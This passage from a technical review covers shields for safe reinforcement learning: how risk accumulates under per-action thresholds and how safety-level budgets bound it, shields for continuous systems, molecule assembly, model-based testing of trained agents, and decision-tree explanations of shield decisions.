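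Both environments are small, and the only baseline was an unshielded agent. The experiments show that the software works and that a shield can help learning, but not how shields compare with other safe RL methods.

### What a threshold guarantees

With a threshold of 1 per cent, more than 1 per cent of runs can still end in disaster. Risk is calculated on the assumption that the agent will take the safest available actions afterwards, but the shield does not enforce this, so the agent may take another risky step after one that went well.

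Consider a constructed example. At every step, a machine can either wait, which is harmless, or take a shortcut that destroys it with a probability of 1 per cent. If the shortcut succeeds, the machine is back where it started and could wait there for ever. The risk of the shortcut is therefore exactly 0.01, and a shield with that threshold allows it every time. If the machine takes it 100 times, the probability of disaster is:

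1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the problem with a thought experiment in which the probability of failure within four steps must not exceed 0.1. An agent can take a certain risky action once without exceeding this limit, but not repeatedly. Pranger and his co-authors would still let the shield allow the action whenever a safe continuation exists, and they concede that an agent could then take it at every step and violate the specification. In other models, forbidding such an action altogether would leave the agent with no allowed actions. A shield could also track the risks already taken, but they object that such shields tend to be overcautious and hard to compute, and that they restrict an agent because of dangers it has already survived.

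The last objection has some merit, because a machine that survives a shortcut unharmed is no worse off than before. But an operator who wants to know what fraction of machines will be lost in a year needs a limit on the risk over the whole run.

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall provide one. They attach a number to each state, called the safety level, as a budget for the risk the agent may still take. The agent starts with the full budget. With every action, it also sets the budgets for the states that may follow. The average of these budgets, weighted by the probabilities of the states, must not exceed the current budget, and no budget may be smaller than the lowest risk achievable from its state.

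With a budget of 0.05 for the whole run, the machine in the example could take its first shortcut and continue with a budget x, provided that:

0.01 · 1 + 0.99 · x ≤ 0.05

The 1 is the risk for a destroyed machine, since disaster is then certain. The largest possible x is about 0.0404. Further shortcuts reduce the budget to 0.0307, 0.0209, 0.0110 and 0.0010, and after the fifth shortcut the remaining budget is too small for another. The probability of disaster over the five shortcuts is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9 per cent. A shield with a threshold of 0.05 for each action would have allowed any number of shortcuts.

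Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the agent can learn in this way keeps to the limit over an infinite run. They also prove that, if the lowest risks are known exactly, the best of all safe policies remains available, so the method need not be overly cautious. The computation was feasible for a version of the game Pac-Man with more than 100,000 states. However, the budgets make the learning problem larger. In two grid worlds where the direct route led through lava, the shielded agent learned much more slowly than an unshielded one, though it also had to find a longer route.

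Like Tempest, this method needs a model of everything that affects safety. The interval shields that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues developed in 2026 use the same kind of budget with probabilities estimated from data. *ProSh* (2025) needs no model, but its guarantee depends on how accurately a learned component estimates danger, and its theory focuses on deterministic environments.

At a threshold of 0, risk does not accumulate, provided that the run starts in a state with a risk of 0 and the property has no horizon. An action with a risk of 0 can lead only to states with a risk of 0, and each of these offers another such action. With a horizon of 14 steps, the agent could walk into a dead end where a crash becomes unavoidable on the fifteenth step, and the shield would react too late. The property in the experiment with the adversary had no horizon, so a threshold of 0 offered protection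 for the whole run.

### Benefits and costs

A shield that forbids all risk can reduce the reward an agent earns. In one demonstration in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a drone delivers a package among buildings while the wind pushes it off course with a probability of 5 per cent. The team used Tempest to compute shields with a horizon of 20 steps and thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05. Lower thresholds led to fewer crashes during training, but at 0 the drone flew all the way round a building. At 0.03 and 0.05, it flew between the buildings, a little farther from the walls than the unshielded drone. These two drones learned faster and earned more reward than both the unshielded drone and the one with a threshold of 0.

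The review lists faster learning as the second main benefit of shields after safety, especially where rewards are rare, because the agent spends its time in places where it can survive. Shields can also hinder learning, because an agent that never sees a dangerous state may learn less about its task.

A shield's most basic limitation is that it depends on a model. It can keep a drone out of every state marked "collision", but it cannot ensure that the drone's camera recognises a wall. If the model wrongly describes a state as harmless, the shield does not protect against it. Accordingly, researchers first used shields in computer games, whose rules they know, and have only recently moved on to robots and self-driving cars.

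### Large and continuous environments

Even a correct model may be too large. Two robots on a grid of 20 × 20 tiles can occupy 400², or 160,000, combinations of positions. A third robot raises the number to 64 million and a fourth to 25.6 billion. According to the review, the best shielding methods can handle billions of states, but real applications may demand far more. Tempest's limit is lower. Pranger and Könighofer acknowledge that all its shield computations store states individually, which restricts them to small models, and they plan to add symbolic methods. The results of QComp 2023 suggest that this could help considerably, although the gain depends on how well the model compresses.

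Many machines also have positions and speeds that vary continuously, so they have infinitely many states. *UPPAAL COSHY* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes Tempest as a tool for discrete systems and presents one for continuous motion. The new tool divides the space of possible states into cells and treats each cell as one state of a game. To find where an action can lead, it picks evenly spaced points in a cell and simulates the action from each. In the paper's main example, a player has to keep a ball bouncing. The ball loses a random amount of speed when it hits the ground, and the player can hit it only when it is at least four metres up.

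The method would give an absolute guarantee if the tool found every possible move between cells. A finite number of simulations can miss rare moves, so Brorholt and colleagues run further statistical tests on the finished shield. Their method can handle systems that Tempest cannot, but it lacks Tempest's proof that the computed risks are correct for the model.

### Assembling molecules

Pranger, Ramsauer and colleagues take a different approach to safety in *Efficient and Safe Molecular Assembly via Reinforcement Learning and Constraint Solving*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. A scanning tunnelling microscope can push single molecules across a surface with its tip, but experts may need months to arrange about 100 atoms by hand. The researchers automate this work in a simulator.

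Their program first assigns each molecule to a place in the target structure, minimizing the total distance. Each molecule needs an empty corridor to its destination. A molecule that lies in another's corridor has to move before it, and a molecule whose destination lies in another's corridor has to move after it. A constraint solver, which searches for values that meet a set of logical conditions, looks for an order that satisfies these rules. If none exists, the program rules out the conflicting assignments and tries again. RL agents then push the molecules along their corridors one at a time.

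In 165 simulated assemblies of up to 420 molecules, the agents moved more than 30,000 molecules with 10 collisions. The solver guarantees an empty corridor for each molecule, but the agents learn from rewards to stay inside it and do not always succeed. For the three types of molecule tested, adherence to the corridor was between 97.3 and 99.8 per cent. The team's next task is to close the gap between the simulator and a real microscope, whose tip can change during the work.

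## Testing a trained agent and explaining a shield

The molecule-pushing agents were judged by counting failures over thousands of simulated moves. With a model of the environment, a tester can learn more from far fewer observations. Tempest computes the risk of every action in every state when it builds a shield. Pranger and his co-authors have used these risks to decide where to test a trained agent and to explain to people why a shield forbids an action.

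### Optimistic and pessimistic estimates

*Test Where Decisions Matter* (Pranger, Chockler and colleagues, 2024) describes how to test a trained agent that runs without a shield. The tester has an MDP of the environment, a safety property and a required probability of staying safe, such as 0.95, and wants to find the states from which the agent meets this requirement. The tester can't read the agent's policy, which is a neural network, but can sample it by giving it a state and noting the action it returns.

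For each state, Tempest computes the highest and lowest probabilities of staying safe that are possible given the decisions sampled so far. The highest is the optimistic estimate, which assumes that the agent takes the safest action in every state where the tester has not yet sampled its decision. The lowest is the pessimistic estimate, which assumes the most dangerous action in those states. The agent's true probability of staying safe lies between the two, because its policy agrees with the sampled decisions.

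Each action also has an optimistic estimate, which before any sampling is just 1 minus its risk. A state's importance is the largest gap between the optimistic estimates of its actions:

importance(s) = highest estimate of any action in s − lowest estimate of any action in s

If the actions in one state have values of 0.99 and 0.40, its importance is 0.59. If those in another have values of 0.95 and 0.94, its importance is only 0.01. The tester samples the policy in the first of these states before the second, because a wrong choice there does more harm. A state in which every action is equally bad has an importance of 0, because the agent's choice there makes no difference.

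Other researchers use a similar measure for rewards. *Know your Trajectory* (2025) describes the gap in value between the best and worst actions as the classic view of a state's importance, but criticizes it for ignoring how decisively the agent prefers one action. The safety version has a related weakness, because it ranks a state where one of seven actions is fatal as high as a state where six are. It also ignores how likely the agent is to reach a state.

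### The testing loop

The method repeats four steps:

1. Tempest computes both estimates for every state. A state counts as safe if its pessimistic estimate reaches the required probability, and as unsafe if its optimistic estimate falls below it. All other states remain undecided.
2. The program ranks the states by importance.
3. It samples the policy in the highest-ranked states, for example the top ten.
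4. It deletes from the model every action that the policy did not choose in those states.

The loop ends when the two estimates differ by less than a set amount in every state (0.05 in the experiments), or when the tester's budget runs out. It must end eventually, because a model with only one action left in each state is a Markov chain, where the best and worst cases are the same.

Suppose the required probability is 0.95 and the policy, sampled in the state whose actions have values of 0.99 and 0.40, chooses the bad action. The program deletes the good one, and the state's optimistic estimate drops to 0.40. The state is now unsafe, because even perfect behaviour afterwards could not reach the required probability. This also changes the importance of neighbouring states. If one of them has an action that always leads to this state and another action worth 0.98, its importance rises from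 0.99 − 0.98 = 0.01 to 0.98 − 0.40 = 0.58, so the program will soon sample the policy there too. The tests work backwards from a hazard until they have found every state from which the agent's choices lead to it.

A high pessimistic estimate proves that a state is safe even if the tester has sampled only a few others. In a room with a pool of lava, the worst possible agent could walk into the lava from almost anywhere, so the pessimistic estimates start low. If the tester then finds that the real agent turns away on every tile from which it could enter the lava, the agent's decisions in the rest of the room no longer matter, because no route ends in the lava.

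Like a shield's guarantee, the proof holds only for the model, so it does not apply to a real floor that is much more slippery than the modelled one. The method also needs a deterministic policy, one that always chooses the same action in the same state, because otherwise a single sample would not show what the agent does there. Pranger and colleagues plan to extend the method to policies that choose actions at random.

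Most other testing methods search for situations in which an agent fails. They can be good at finding failures, but when no test fails, they don't measure how much of the environment the tests have covered. In 2021, Chockler had already ranked policies' decisions using statistics from runs of a policy and slightly altered versions of it. The new ranking covers every state in the model, including those that no run has reached.

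### Clusters

When there are millions of states, even the important ones may be too many to test individually. The program can then group similar important states into clusters and test a fixed share of each cluster. Each test here is an actual run, in which the agent starts from the chosen state and acts for a set number of steps. If any run violates the property, the program marks the whole cluster as unsafe. Otherwise, it marks the whole cluster as safe.

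Both verdicts can be wrong. Labelling a safe state unsafe is overcautious, but the method loses its guarantee if it labels an unsafe state safe. Suppose the program tests 5 states in a cluster of 25, and the agent fails in only one of the 25. The program then has an 80 per cent chance of missing the fault. If the agent fails in five of the 25 states, the program still misses all of them about 29 per cent of the time. Clustering works best when the agent behaves similarly in similar situations. This is plausible for many networks, but it is an assumption about the agent being tested.

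### Four benchmarks

Pranger and colleagues compared their method with two others. The first uses the same model and estimates but samples the policy in random order, so the comparison isolates the effect of the ranking. The second is random testing, which needs no model and runs the agent from random states.

The smallest safety benchmark is a grid of 7 × 7 tiles with lava surrounded by slippery ground. The agent can face in four directions, which gives 196 states. The required probability of staying safe was 1. The team tested one agent trained from a single starting position and another trained from random positions. For the first agent, 33 samples over five rounds were enough to classify 145 states as safe and the other 51 as unsafe. When the tester sampled states in random order, it had to sample almost all of them. Plain random testing found only a few of the states from which the agent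 could end up in the lava. The agent trained from random positions passed after one round in every state where safety was possible.

In the second benchmark, a drone has to fly between buildings in wind. The model has 25,517 states, and the required safety probability is 0.95. The policies came from a control method designed to be safe, and the team tested one for each of five levels of wind noise. At the three lower levels, the drone met the requirement wherever any policy could have. At level 0.75, it failed in 15 states where it could have been safe, and at the highest level, 1.0, it failed in 775 such states. Random testing with 50,000 queries produced an average of 613 failed tests at level 0.75 and 1,120 at level 1.0. These counts are a poor measure of the policy. At level 0.75, the policy was at fault in only 15 states, so most of the 613 failures must have been bad luck or have started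 where no policy could have met the requirement.

In Atari Skiing, the third benchmark, a skier must avoid trees and poles. The model has about 2.2 million states, which record the skier's position, tilt and speed. The team took a trained agent from a public website and tested 20 per cent of the states in each cluster. Clusters of 25 states on average reduced the number of tests by up to a factor of five, which is roughly what one would expect from testing one state in five. Larger clusters saved less, because each failure marked more states as unsafe and led to more tests around them. The agent was robust and collided only when it started too close to an obstacle, but this result is inferred from clusters and is not a proof.

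The last benchmark shows that the method can also test performance. The team modelled part of Barcelona with 426 states, and an agent had to drive to the Sagrada Família within 100 steps without entering a one-way street from the wrong end. Here the estimates are the best and worst expected rewards, and the important states are the crossings where a wrong turn lowers the expected reward most. One agent took wrong turns at several crossings. Random testing with 2,000 queries found about 13 states from which it failed, whereas the model-based tests classified all 426. A second agent drove optimally from every state.

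The table shows how much time the ranking saved when everything else stayed the same.

| Test | States | Ranked order | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava grid, first agent | 196 | 12.3 s | 25.6 s |
| Barcelona, first agent | 426 | 24.7 s | 36.8 s |
| Barcelona, second agent | 426 | about 9.8 s | about 9.8 s |
| Drone, lowest noise | 25,517 | 269 s | 1,793 s |
| Drone, highest noise | 25,517 | 2,422 s | 4,016 s |

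The method does produce savings, but the random-order method is a weak baseline. Sampling the drone's policy took only about 0.02 seconds in total, and nearly all the remaining time went into computation. A tester could have sampled all 25,517 states at once and analysed the resulting Markov chain once, an alternative the team did not report. Reducing the number of samples matters more when each one takes longer. In Atari Skiing, clustering cut the time spent querying the agent from 35.9 to 8.5 minutes and the total time from 127 to 86 minutes.

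No other group seems to have published a direct comparison with this method. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni and colleagues, 2025) addresses two problems that are relevant to it. The first is that a tester learns nothing about an agent from its failure on a test that no agent could pass. In experiments with four simple games, the share of generated tests that at least one strong agent could pass ranged from about 40 to about 90 per cent. The optimistic estimate solves this problem wherever a model exists, because it shows directly whether a state can be survived. The second problem is that tests designed to defeat one agent may not defeat others. In Breakout, such tests defeated only about a quarter of the other strong agents. A tester could reuse Pranger's first ranking for every agent because it depends only on the environment, but later rankings depend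 on how the particular agent has behaved.

### Four kinds of state

An operator watching a shield at work wants to know why it has just blocked an action. The shield's table is only a long list of states and the actions permitted in each. Rieder and colleagues replace the table with decision trees, which explain the shield's decision through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the car ahead is less than 20 metres away.

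A single tree for a whole shield tends to become very large. A tree for an ordinary policy ends in one action at each leaf, so five actions need at most five different labels. A shield may allow any combination of the five, and there are 31 combinations with at least one action. The team therefore split the explanation into levels, beginning with four categories of state:

- In a safe state, the risk of every action is at or below the threshold.
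- In a critical state, some actions are at or below the threshold and others are above it.
- In a dangerous state, no violation has occurred yet, but every action is above the threshold.
- In an unsafe state, the violation has already happened.

The category depends on both the surroundings and the threshold. The robot on the icy tile could go north with a risk of 0.1 or east with a risk of 0.029. If these are its only actions, its tile is safe at a threshold of 0.1, critical at 0.05 and dangerous at 0.01.

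### Three levels of explanation

Before the agent starts, the program builds the level-one tree, which sorts all states into the four categories. Level two has a separate tree for each critical or dangerous leaf of the first tree, showing which actions the shield allows there. Level three is a tree of possible futures for a single forbidden action in a single state, showing how that action can lead to a violation even if the agent takes only the safest actions afterwards.

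In the team's introductory example, a car is at position 3 and an obstacle is at position 7, and the operator wants to know why the car may not keep its speed. The first tree shows that the state is critical because the obstacle is between 3 and 10 metres away. The second shows that only braking is allowed when the obstacle is less than 5 metres away. The third shows the car moving to position 5, after which it hits the obstacle within two steps even if it brakes.

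To build the tree of futures, the program looks for the most probable sequences of events that begin with the forbidden action and end in a violation, adding up their probabilities until the sum exceeds the threshold. In a Frozen Lake world, a grid of slippery tiles with holes, the threshold was 0.075 and the shield forbade the agent to go north from position (6, 7). The sequences in the tree had a combined probability of 0.08, enough to justify the ban. The real risk of going north is at least 0.08 and may be higher, because the program stopped searching once it passed the threshold.

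The trees at the first two levels reproduce the shield exactly, unlike trees that only imitate a neural network and may differ from it in some states. But they do not explain the agent itself. If the shield allows three actions, the trees show why the others are forbidden but not why the agent prefers one of the three.

### How small the trees are

Rieder and colleagues measured how easy a tree is to understand by counting its nodes. On random Frozen Lake grids of up to 50 × 50 tiles, with holes in about 15 per cent of the tiles, the trees were several orders of magnitude smaller than the shield's table and took about two seconds to build. The trees stayed small at every grid size when 4 per cent of the tiles were holes, but grew when 20 per cent were, because a tile surrounded by several holes is often dangerous instead of critical, which complicates the boundary between the two categories.

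The other tests involved a car that must keep 20 metres away from other vehicles on a highway, and an aircraft that must taxi along a centre line. The threshold was 0 in both tests.

| Scenario | Table entries | Single tree | Level one | Level two (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
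| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Aircraft | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| Aircraft, slippery ground | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

The gain is largest on the three-lane highway with variable speed. A single tree reduces 232,216 table entries to 555 nodes, while with the hierarchy, a reader needs only one tree of 57 nodes and another of about 45. The paper's appendix gives different sizes for this scenario, just under 70 nodes and 36 on average, but the two trees together are still much smaller than the single tree.

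In three of the six scenarios, the hierarchy does not help by this measure. With two lanes and a fixed speed, the single tree and the level-one tree each have 7 nodes, but finding the allowed actions also requires a level-two tree, which brings the hierarchy's total to 10. With three lanes and a fixed speed, the hierarchy has 19.5 nodes and the single tree has 18. On slippery ground, the totals are 38 and 37. Most of the reduction in these cases comes from using a tree rather than from the hierarchy.

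Some trees at level two are also much larger than the average. On the two-lane highway with variable speed, one tree has 81 nodes and the others are small. An operator who needs that tree faces 9 + 81 = 90 nodes, not much fewer than the 113 of the single tree. But a reader with one question follows only a single path from the top to a leaf, so the length of that path may matter more than the total number of nodes.

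Much of the compactness comes from features that a designer adds to raw data such as positions and speeds. One such feature is the distance left before the car has to react. With features like this, the tree for the aircraft contains a rule that a pilot could remember: the shield has to intervene if the heading is off by more than 12 degrees. The team found that one more feature would drastically shrink the tree for the largest highway scenario, but inventing it requires detailed knowledge of the problem. They want to automate the invention of such features.

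An exact explanation of a shield repeats any mistakes in the shield's model. When the team trained agents on the three-lane highway with variable speed, a few crashes occurred despite the shield's threshold of 0, because the model did not match the simulator perfectly. The trees come from the same model, so they would also have misled an operator about those situations.

Nobody has yet tested whether these trees help people. Rieder and colleagues name three items of future work: a user study, explanations in everyday language written by generative AI, and a focus on the states that a trained agent visits often. *ReShap* (2026) describes a direct test of understanding in which 50 people saw situations from the game Ms. Pac-Man together with a decision tree and had to work out which action the tree prescribed. The researchers recorded the participants' accuracy, response time and trust in the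 tree. A similar study of shields could test how well people identify the allowed actions in a given state, and compare those who use the hierarchy with those who use the single tree.
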